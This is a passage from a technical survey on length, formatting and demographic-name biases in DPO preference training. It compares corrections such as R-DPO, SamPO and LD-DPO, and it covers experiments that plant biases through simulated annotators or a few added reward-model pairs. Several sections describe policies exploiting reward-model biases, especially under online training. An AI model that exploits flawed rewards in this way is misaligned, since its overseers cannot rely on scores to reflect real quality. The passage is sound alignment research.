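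Longer answers can move DPO's reward margin more in either direction, because the implicit reward sums over tokens. Suppose two answers are equally good, one 100 tokens long and the other 20, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.5 for the long answer and 0.1 for the short one. The model now predicts that the long answer wins 60% of the time, even though the change per token was the same in both. If every token's log-probability had fallen by 0.05 instead, the long answer would have had the lower reward.

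Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO makes answers longer for a second reason, separate from the labels, because a long chosen answer has too much influence on training and a short one too little.

The derivation of DPO requires the sum, so it is not a mistake. If long and short answers won equally often, the updates at the start of training would tend to cancel, because they would lower the probability of the long answers' tokens as often as they raised it. The sum can lengthen answers by itself only if something breaks this symmetry.

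In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer two arguments. The first is that when the chosen answer is less probable than the rejected one, as longer answers usually are, the loss is more sensitive to the chosen answer's probability. This is true only of derivatives with respect to probabilities. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are the same size, and the factor that made them differ cancels out of the update to the network's weights.

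Their other argument is more convincing. Raising the probability of a long chosen answer makes long answers more likely, but lowering the probability of a long rejected answer doesn't necessarily make short ones more likely, because the lost probability may go elsewhere.

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about a set of articles. The rejected answer was the longer one in at least 98% of the training pairs. At a low learning rate, DPO shortened the average answer from 28 words to 15. At twice that rate, the average rose to 223 words, and over a third of the answers no longer had the required format. So DPO doesn't always lengthen answers, but it can do so even when the labels favour short ones.

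Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the sum more directly. From UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, they took 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and another 27,000 in which it was shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, including mathematics and instruction following. The starting model scored 49.7. Training with DPO on the first set raised the score to 51.0, but training on the second lowered it to 40.6. They then repeated the training on the second set with a loss that sums over the same number of tokens for both answers, and the model scored 49.7. Only the loss had changed, so the sum seems to damage a model when the rejected answers are longer. The test doesn't show how much of DPO's usual lengthening comes from the sum.

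### Three corrections

R-DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward. The algebra that produces the DPO loss then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l)\big)\big]$$

At the start of training, R-DPO with α = 0.01 gives a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one a 73% chance of winning, compared with 50% under DPO. Length already accounts for part of the choice, so the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the predicted chance is 27%, and the policy learns more. R-DPO's length term has the same form as the annotator bias in the model of Ferrara and colleagues, with α as the bias per token. R-DPO assumes that annotators overvalue every extra token by the same amount on every prompt, and the developer has to choose that amount.

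SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, changes the sums. It finds the length of the shorter answer, $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$, draws that many token positions at random from each answer, and adds up only those:

$$u_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \rho_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \rho_t(y_l), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T_m$$

The model still processes both answers in full, and the sampled token positions change at every training step. SamPO relies on a random sample of tokens to represent the whole answer. If a long answer's value lies in one sentence, the sample may leave most of that sentence out of the sum.

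LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. It replaces an answer's log-probability with

$$\log \hat{\pi}(y) = \sum_{t \le T_m} \log p_t \;+\; \kappa \sum_{t > T_m} \log p_t, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the text before it. (Liu and colleagues write α for κ.) At κ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at κ = 0 the end of the longer answer doesn't count at all. The method assumes that the extra tokens contain a mixture of useful content and mere length, in the same proportion for every pair.

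The table applies each loss to the example of the 100-token and 20-token answers, with every token's log-ratio set to 0.05. The weight scales the update, and the table gives it for the case where the annotator chooses the long answer.

| Loss | Predicted chance that the long answer wins | Weight of the pair | Tokens of the long answer that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 0.40 | 100 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 77% | 0.23 | 100 |
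| SamPO | 50% | 0.50 | 20 |
| LD-DPO, κ = 0.5 | 55% | 0.45 | 20 in full, 80 at half weight |

SamPO gives this pair a larger weight than DPO does, but applies it to a fifth as many of the long answer's tokens. If annotators do prefer long answers, a policy trained with SamPO can still learn that preference from the labels. R-DPO corrects for the preference but still sums over more tokens for the longer answer.

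### How length-controlled win rates work

Testing these methods requires a measure that long answers can't easily inflate. The usual choice is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added to an existing benchmark. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

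$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(a + b\,\tanh\frac{\Delta \ell}{s} + c\,d_x\Big)$$

Here $a$ represents the model's general strength, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ represents the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero and averaging over the instructions estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

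The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to game. GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The length-controlled win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) from 0.94 to 0.98.

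### Results in 2024 and afterwards

Park and colleagues measured ordinary win rates by having GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to the chosen answers in the data. R-DPO brought answer lengths close to those of the fine-tuned starting model without a statistically significant change in win rate. R-DPO did better than DPO when their answers were about the same length. With a small β, its win rate was nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR than that of DPO at β = 0.5.

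On HH-RLHF, R-DPO's win rate also kept improving for two full passes through the data. Ordinary DPO's win rate peaked within the first tenth of a pass, by which point its answers had almost doubled in length. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which the GPT-4 judge scores higher, and then fails to learn subtler features.

The SamPO and LD-DPO papers both report results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate, then the average answer length in tokens.

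| Training | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9%, 421 | 38.3%, 326 |
| DPO | 23.2%, 422 | 40.2%, 393 |
| R-DPO | 27.4%, 377 | 41.1%, 318 |
| SamPO | 32.0%, 375 | 40.8%, 368 |
| LD-DPO | not tested | 44.0%, 308 |

Even the starting model's scores differ widely between columns, so only scores within the same column can be usefully compared. SamPO beats DPO by 8.8 points in its own paper and by 0.6 points in the LD-DPO paper. DPO made answers 20% longer in one set of runs and did not lengthen them in the other.

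LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six of Liu and colleagues' settings, which were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's on this benchmark. But they report LD-DPO at the best κ for each model, while they used a single α of 0.05 for R-DPO. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) tuned R-DPO on validation data for its own experiments and chose an α of 0.003. The right value depends on the model and the data, but a difference this large suggests that R-DPO might have done better with more tuning.

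SamPO's other results were mostly good. On HH-RLHF, a Pythia model trained with SamPO beat its fine-tuned starting model in 82.8% of comparisons, with answers averaging 113 tokens. With DPO, the win rate was 74.5% and answers averaged 250 tokens. On TL;DR, SamPO also had the higher win rate, but its summaries were longer, at 70 tokens to DPO's 54. Lu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on a 72-billion-parameter model, far larger than most in this field. Annotators found 78% of its answers acceptable after SamPO and 72% after DPO, but the researchers did not report answer length for this evaluation.

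A later comparison supports SamPO. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), SamPO raised the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 12.9% under DPO to 22.4%. The raw win rate also rose, from 10.6% to 15.6%, although answers became 16% shorter, so the improvement doesn't depend on the length adjustment. Down-sampling did nothing for SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. *SteadyThought* (2026) explains that SimPO already removes the dependence on length.

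In Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, the rejected answers are nearly always longer. A model trained on this data with SamPO reached 57.3% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, slightly above the starting model's 56.2%, but its answers shrank to two words, such as "Answer: C." SamPO equalises the sums, but this didn't remove the labels' preference for short answers. That may not be the whole explanation, since KTO, a related method that doesn't compare answers in pairs, also ended up with two-word answers. Correcting length also left other biases in place when Ferrara and colleagues retested R-DPO and SamPO on human labels.

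### When a longer answer is better

With LD-DPO, Llama 3 Instruct performed best at κ = 0.5 rather than at κ = 0, where only the part up to the shorter answer's length counts. This suggests that the extra length has some value. Performance fell when κ was lowered below 0.5, because most of the shortening had already happened and going further mainly discarded content. The best κ was 0.3 for the instruction-tuned Llama 2 and 0.6 for Qwen2. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models learn more from the extra text, although three models are limited evidence for this.

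In Lu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, SimPO shortened answers to an average of 15 tokens. In one example, the preferred answer offered to provide some links, while SimPO's answer was just "Sure!" SimPO still beat the starting model in 79% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee that a short answer is complete.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate useful information from padding. They had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers and then judge them against the originals. Detailed versions beat the originals, and the originals beat concise versions. But repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate, and so did filling it with broad, unrelated detail. GPT-4 rewarded information and penalised padding in these tests, but judges differ in this respect, as Soumik's length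 test showed.

Length-controlled win rates can't separate the benefit of extra content from the benefit of length itself. If a longer answer wins because of its extra content, the regression that adjusts for length can attribute some of that benefit to length and remove it. Hu and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments of GPT-4's answers under three instructions, using GPT-4's ordinary answers as the baseline.

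| Instruction | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate is much closer to what people chose. Hu and colleagues see this as a fault in length control, but people can overvalue length too, and the adjusted score estimates something different, the win rate if the answers were equally long. Still, the comparison shows that the adjustment can remove a preference that people hold.

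One proposed correction is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. By this measure, DPO raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 on ordinary AlpacaEval. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gain was 7.0 points with the correction and 8.3 without it. Length seems to have inflated DPO's gains, but most of the improvement remained after the correction.

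Controlling for length can also reverse a ranking. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had a raw win rate of 70.4% when trained with DPO and 66.1% when trained with SimPO. The length-controlled win rates were 66.9% for DPO and 73.1% for SimPO.

In their padding test, Fein and colleagues separated length from quality by holding correctness fixed. Separating the two is harder for most open-ended requests, and the prompt often doesn't indicate how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) therefore proposes stating a length limit in the prompt, so that the user decides how much detail is enough. In the paper's experiments, one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

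## Why offline DPO is a controlled setting for testing corrections

Published tests of the length corrections disagree, and it is hard to tell why because the tests differ in much besides the correction. SamPO, for instance, had a large advantage over DPO in one paper and almost none in another. To find out what a correction does, researchers need two training runs that differ only in the correction. Offline DPO makes such runs easy to set up and repeat with little compute.

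### Holding everything else fixed

An offline DPO run depends on the prompts, the answers, the labels, the reference model, the loss, the training settings (β, learning rate and number of steps) and a random seed, which affects details such as the order of the pairs. If two runs differ only in the loss and the seed, any difference between the resulting policies comes from one of those two. Repeating both runs with several seeds shows how much the policies vary with the seed, and a difference well beyond that variation comes from the loss. The same reasoning applies to a correction that changes only the labels.

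In online training, a correction that shortens the policy's answers also changes the text the policy trains on after the first round. Researchers can still compare the final policies with and without the correction, but they can't easily tell how much of the difference came from the new loss and how much from the new answers. Offline training avoids this problem because it adds no new answers.

The training settings need to be controlled as carefully as the data. Ferrara and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain DPO on labels that favoured one kind of name, using low-rank adaptation at two learning rates. With the same labels and loss, quadrupling the learning rate raised the policy's probability for the favoured kind from 0.952 to 0.996, which moved the odds from about 20 to 1 to about 250 to 1. A correction that only slowed training would therefore appear to remove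 some bias.

Full fine-tuning of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on preference data took 70 to 150 minutes per run on a single A100 GPU. Comparing DPO against one correction, with three seeds each, would take 7 to 15 hours. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with low-rank adaptation took 7 to 9 hours per run, so the same comparison would take about two days.

### Planting a bias in name signatures

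Even a perfectly matched comparison doesn't show how much bias there was to remove. With real annotators, nobody can separate bias from quality using the labels alone. Ferrara and colleagues therefore built Signed-UltraFeedback, a dataset in which they chose the bias themselves.

The dataset started as 8,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, each with GPT-4's quality scores for both answers. Removing pairs with an answer of fewer than five words left 7,177. Many of the answers have an added signature with a first name and a surname. The 89 first names come from published studies of discrimination and of bias in language data. Each is coded as a woman's or a man's and as white or black, so a signed answer has both a gender and a race attribute. The surnames come from a neutral list.

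The pairs are of three kinds:

- In 2,887 quality pairs, the two original answers are both unsigned or have the same name, so the labels depend only on quality.
- In 1,462 swap pairs, the same answer appears twice under names that differ in one attribute, so the labels depend only on bias.
- In the other 2,828 pairs, two different answers have names from different groups, and quality competes with bias.

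Sixty simulated annotators supply the labels, four for each pair. Annotator $k$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(0.5\,(s_1 - s_2) + \theta_k \cdot [\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)]\big)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are GPT-4's scores on a scale of 1 to 10. The vector $\delta$ records whether the name is woman-coded and whether it is black-coded, and $\theta_k$ contains the annotator's bias on each attribute. With a bias of 1, the favoured name is worth two points of quality. Such an annotator would be undecided between an answer scored 6 with the favoured name and one scored 8 without it.

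The annotators belong to three classes of twenty. The planned average biases towards woman-coded names are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and those towards black-coded names are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.0. Both attributes have an overall average of 1.0, but one class leans away from black-coded names. Individual annotators vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 0.8. The design includes one bias that most annotators share and one that they disagree on. The researchers invented the annotators, so the design does not measure human prejudice.

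Disagreement makes a bias look smaller in the pooled votes than it is. The sixty sampled biases average 1.00 for woman-coded names and 1.13 for black-coded names. Yet woman-coded names win 72% of their swap pairs (log-odds 0.95), while black-coded names win only 67% (log-odds 0.70). Estimating the biases from these win rates would put them in the wrong order.

Ferrara and colleagues replaced the names in the majority-chosen answers with random ones before fine-tuning the reference model on them, so that the bias would enter only through preference training. The fine-tuned reference model picks each group of names about equally often.

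### What plain DPO learned

Ferrara and colleagues trained three models with β = 0.1 for 1,000 steps of 32 judgments each. The table gives the probability of each kind of name, averaged over three seeds for the DPO runs.

| Model | Woman-coded, reference | Woman-coded, after DPO | Black-coded, reference | Black-coded, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.517 | 0.991 |
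| Mistral 7B | 0.466 | 0.988 | 0.503 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.521 | 0.986 |

The 95% intervals are no wider than ±0.012, so seed variation can't explain shifts this large. But the intervals cover only repeated training on one set of labels from one reference model. Drawing sixty new annotators would add variation, which matters little for a jump from 0.50 to 0.96 but could matter when two corrections differ by a few points.

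Because the bias is known, one can also estimate how close these runs came to DPO's ideal solution. At β = 0.1, given the votes on swap pairs, that solution would shift the log-odds by about 9.5 for woman-coded names and 7.0 for black-coded names, taking both probabilities above 0.999. The 0.5-billion-parameter model shifted by about 3.3 and 4.6. For woman-coded names, this was only about a third of the ideal shift, even though the probability reached 0.964.

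Surprisingly, the attribute with the weaker bias in the votes shifted more, which tokenisation may partly explain. Nearly every white-coded name is a single token, whereas most black-coded names take two or three tokens and many share an opening such as "La" or "De", so training on one of them may raise the probability of others.

The simulated votes also follow exactly the biased Bradley-Terry model assumed by BA-DPO, the correction being tested. Signed-UltraFeedback is therefore a fair test of how much bias plain DPO learns, but a favourable one for BA-DPO.

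### Measuring the trained policy

Ferrara and colleagues use four measurements, because a policy can do well on any one of them for the wrong reason.

The attribute rate is how often the policy shows the attribute. For the names, the researchers took 300 held-out prompts that ask for a signature, kept the reference model's answer fixed, and measured the policy's probability for each of the 89 names at the point where the signature begins. Counting signatures in sampled answers would have distorted the rate. The reference model gives black-coded names a total probability of 0.517, yet 79% of the signatures it writes are black-coded. The sampling method discards improbable tokens, and it discards black-coded names less often because several of them share a first token. After DPO, three names (Latisha, Latonya and Latoya) accounted for 87% of the signatures.

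The held-out gap shows whether the implicit reward has learned the annotators' bias. Ferrara and colleagues use the implicit reward to predict labels held out of training, then subtract its accuracy on pairs where both answers have the same attribute from its accuracy on mixed pairs. A policy that shares the annotators' bias predicts their labels better on mixed pairs, where the bias can affect the choice. The paper reports this gap for only one run, plain DPO on the name data, where it was 9.5 percentage points.

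The gap can reveal a bias that the answers hardly show. Ferrara and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 real annotators, who favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured markedly longer answers. DPO made the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers 96 tokens longer but raised its Markdown rate only from 58.3% to 61.8%, a change smaller than the uncertainty across seeds. Yet the gap for Markdown was 6.6 points, with an interval of ±2.5. From the answers alone, they might have concluded that the model had not learned the preference for Markdown.

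A gap of zero isn't always the right target, though. In swap pairs, the two texts differ only in the name, so an unbiased policy has to guess, which alone tends to lower its accuracy on mixed pairs. Mixed pairs in real data may also be easier or harder to judge for reasons unrelated to bias.

The third measurement is answer quality, scored by a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The researchers first delete the signatures from the policy's answers so that the names can't affect the score. Plain DPO raised this score from −3.30 to −2.63 at 0.5 billion parameters. By this reward model's scores, then, the rest of the answer improved even as the policy learned the bias, and a good correction should keep that improvement. Deleting signatures doesn't protect the score from the reward model's other biases, such as the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in models from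 the same series. The researchers also can't remove length from an answer the way they remove a signature.

The last measurement is the KL divergence from the reference model, averaged per token over the policy's own answers. It was 0.038 for plain DPO at 0.5 billion parameters. A policy that training had barely changed would have a KL near zero and hardly any bias, but it would also have learned hardly anything else.

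### Holding the answers fixed too

Some corrections delete or rewrite pairs, which changes the answers the policy learns from as well as the bias. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, measured how much the choice of answers affects performance. They used a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, combined them into different DPO datasets, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on each dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training with UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three seeds.

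| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the best chosen answers with low-ranked ones lowered performance by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answers with high-ranked ones lowered it by 2.9. Either change also narrows the difference in quality within each pair, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the chosen answers' quality. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the difference was held about constant, whereas a wider difference added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen answers were identical.

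In the published comparisons, SamPO's largest gain over DPO was 9.5 points. A filter that happened to discard pairs with poor chosen answers could produce a similar gain without correcting any bias. Researchers who test a filter should check whether it changed the average quality of the chosen answers, as well as comparing it with DPO on the full dataset.

"Quality" here means a high score from a Skywork reward model, which may favor lists or jargon, and the AlpacaEval judge may have the same bias. But training on the highest-ranked chosen answers also led to higher scores than training on the low-ranked ones (64.8 against 61.4) on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with no judge for formatting to influence. Better content probably explains at least part of the effect.

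Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO would ideally learn from a given set of answers. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds whether or not the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason. Suppose 55% of the chosen answers and 45% of the rejected ones contain a list, and the two groups don't differ otherwise. The odds of a list are then about 1.5 times as high among the chosen answers, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies its odds of writing a list by about 55. Annotators who pick the list 60% of the time would have nearly the same effect, but nobody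 needs to have preferred lists, because the large models that wrote the chosen answers may just have used more of them. Blank and colleagues explained the growth of sycophancy in Olmo 3 in much the same way.

### Planting a format bias in a reward model

In Signed-UltraFeedback, the policy trains directly on the labels. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead planted a bias in a reward model, then compared offline and online training against that model.

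The first experiment tested existing preference models on pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, with 200 pairs per feature. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.8% and the version with a list 75.8%. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled most of the Skywork dataset, favoured bold text 98% of the time but lists only 50.5%, so the advantage of lists in Skywork is less likely to come from a preference for lists themselves. ArmoRM may have been responding to bold text or better content in the same answers.

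Another reward model, OffsetBias, is an earlier model trained further on data designed to counteract several known biases. That data didn't address formatting, and OffsetBias favoured lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the earlier model.

To plant a formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed every pair that contained the formatting feature. They then added a few pairs that compared the same answer with and without the feature, and labeled the version with it as chosen. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on each mixture.

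| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Favours the bold version | Favours the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, about 100 planted pairs were enough to turn the reward model's indifference to lists into a clear preference. However, the planted pairs were the only mixed pairs left in the data, and they all pointed the same way. In an ordinary dataset, 100 such pairs would compete with thousands of others. The effect was stronger when Zhang and colleagues trained on the original data without removing or planting any pairs, with the reward model favouring bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

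They also tried to remove this natural bias. Deleting every pair with bold text or a list brought both preferences close to 50%, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. A reward model with two outputs did better. Training makes the sum of the outputs predict the labels, while pushing one output to correlate with the amount of formatting and the other not to. Developers can then drop the first output. This brought the preferences to 50.5% for bold text and 53.0% for lists, with a safety accuracy of 82.9%. Bold text is so rare that many batches contain none, which made the correlation unstable, so the researchers had to group pairs with bold text together to keep the reward model accurate.

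### Offline and online training against the same reward

Zhang and colleagues trained their policies using a reward model with both biases planted. For offline DPO, the starting model generated five answers to each of 60,000 prompts before training, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected answers. Iterative DPO used the same number of prompts but split them into three rounds, with the current policy generating the answers for each round. They also trained a policy with PPO. All three policies started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that rarely used bold text.

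| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Both online methods produced more formatting than offline DPO, and iterative DPO produced the most. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy was after 60,000. So more answers from the starting model seem to have added little bias, and the bias grew when the policy trained on its own newer answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit a reward model's biases more efficiently because they keep exploring.

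Besides using new answers, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy at the start of each iterative round, so the penalty for moving away from the reference started again from zero. If every round reached its ideal solution, three rounds would shift the log-odds of an attribute three times as far as one round at the same β. Iterative DPO shifted the log-odds of bold text by 4.6, compared with 2.5 for offline DPO, and those of lists by 1.2, compared with 0.8. Both ratios are below two, so the changing reference model could account for the whole difference. Repeating the iterative runs with the original reference model would separate its effect from that of the new answers. PPO also had a weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.1, though the two methods' coefficients aren't strictly comparable.

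The planted pairs may not explain all the bold text either. Another group had trained the same starting model using iterative DPO and a different reward model with no planted bias, and 41.5% of the resulting model's answers contained bold text.

When Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 3 Instruct, which already used a lot of formatting, offline DPO further increased its use of bold text and lists. This happened even with the reward model trained on data without either feature. Best-of-N selection also increased both, but modestly. With the reward model that had both biases, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

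### What offline DPO leaves out

In offline DPO, the policy trains on a fixed dataset, so it cannot generate an answer, receive a mistakenly high score and learn to produce more like it. Experiments with offline DPO can therefore measure how much of the bias in the labels the policy learns and how much a correction reduces it. They cannot show whether the policy would exploit other errors in the reward if it were trained on its own scored answers, so a good result on fixed data can be misleading.

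A second difference is that an offline DPO experiment tests an implicit reward, whereas most online systems use an explicit one from a separate reward model. The two may generalise differently. In the preference-distillation study by Zhang and colleagues, the explicit reward model was more accurate on new answers, although both kinds were trained on the same pairs.

They trace this to how each reward is built. The explicit model adds only one small layer to the network, while the implicit reward depends, for every token, on an output layer covering the whole vocabulary. This makes the implicit reward more flexible. In a further test with randomly flipped labels, it memorised them completely, while the explicit model stayed at chance. The explicit model's failure may partly reflect the shared training settings, since both rewards use the same underlying network.

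This could make a DPO policy more likely than a reward model to learn quirks of individual pairs. It is weaker evidence about shared biases, which recur across thousands of pairs and which either kind of reward can learn. Researchers could test this directly with Signed-UltraFeedback by training a reward model on the same votes and comparing its preference for each name on the swap pairs with the DPO policy's.

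Wrong labels can also affect offline and online training very differently. The same preference-distillation study randomly flipped some labels and measured how often each policy beat the starting model under the "true" reward.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 16.8% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, offline DPO learned almost nothing and stayed near the starting model's level. Iterative DPO fell far below that level, and its win rate dropped in every round, from 24.4% to 18.7% to 16.8%, because it kept optimising against a reward model that had learned very little about real preferences. The label errors were random, so the experiment doesn't test shared bias, but nothing in the offline results indicated that iterative DPO would collapse.

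One small comparison favours offline training. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter European language model, on its own answers, scored by a Skywork reward model. On a set of Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. With online DPO, the score stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's and varied more.

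They interpret the result as the online policy amplifying the reward model's biases through a feedback loop. The result doesn't test that explanation, because they tracked task scores here, not biases. The online version also chose from 16 answers per prompt, compared with 64 offline, which would have given it weaker chosen answers. They call the comparison "suggestive", since it covers one online method and one language.

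For theoretical support, they cite a proof by Pan and colleagues that online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The proof covers only the case where the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy. When Pan and colleagues tested that case, the two methods did about equally well, with win rates of 37.6% for online DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning on UltraFeedback prompts. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary online training, where the policy also writes the chosen answers. Measuring an attribute's rate after every round, with the reward model and the reference model held fixed, would test the feedback loop more directly.

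## Correcting the data or the reward model

An offline DPO policy picks up the biases in its labels. Before the policy trains, developers can change the preference pairs, change how a reward model learns from them, or adjust a trained reward model. Changing the pairs affects the policy whether it learns from them directly through DPO or through a reward model, but changing the reward model affects the policy only if that model labels pairs or scores answers, so it has no effect on DPO with the original labels.

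### Relabelling

If annotators marked the wrong answer as better, a developer can swap the labels. Movva and colleagues did this in the LMArena data, where voters often preferred an answer that complied with a toxic request to one that refused it. They used a sparse autoencoder to score each pair by how much the two answers differed in refusing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the highest-scoring pairs and trained a reward model on the corrected data, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

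With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It had evidently learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels swapped, it scored 46.2%, so it still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The paper's headline gain of 37% is the difference between these two scores in percentage points. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. These results are for a reward model, and a policy trained on the relabelled data might behave differently.

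Swapping labels uses the data more efficiently than deleting pairs. Suppose refusals lose 90 of 100 mixed pairs. Swapping 40 of those labels gives an even split and keeps all 100 pairs. Reaching an even split by deletion means removing 80 pairs, which leaves only 20, and filtering out formatted pairs has already been shown to lower accuracy.

Swapping a label is correct only if the other answer is better, but the refusal feature detects refusals whether or not the request deserved one. In the pairs where the feature is strongest, the request was usually toxic. Further down the ranking, more of the swapped pairs may contain a harmless request, and those would teach the reward model to favour needless refusals. Testing on harmless requests would show how far down the ranking it is safe to swap labels.

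Relabelling data to correct one preference can also leave a related one unchanged. LMArena's voters favoured answers with sexual or intimate descriptions as well, and this preference was just as strong after Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

The same swaps matter for evaluation, because LMArena ranks models by these votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

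### Counterfactual augmentation

If the original labels are reasonable but a reward model has learned from them to wrongly favor some attribute, a developer can add pairs in which the answer with that attribute is rejected. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues start from pairs in which neither answer has the attribute. They use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and leave the chosen answer unchanged.

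An invented pair about the boiled egg shows the change for jargon. The user again wants a firm yolk.

| | Original pair | Augmented pair |
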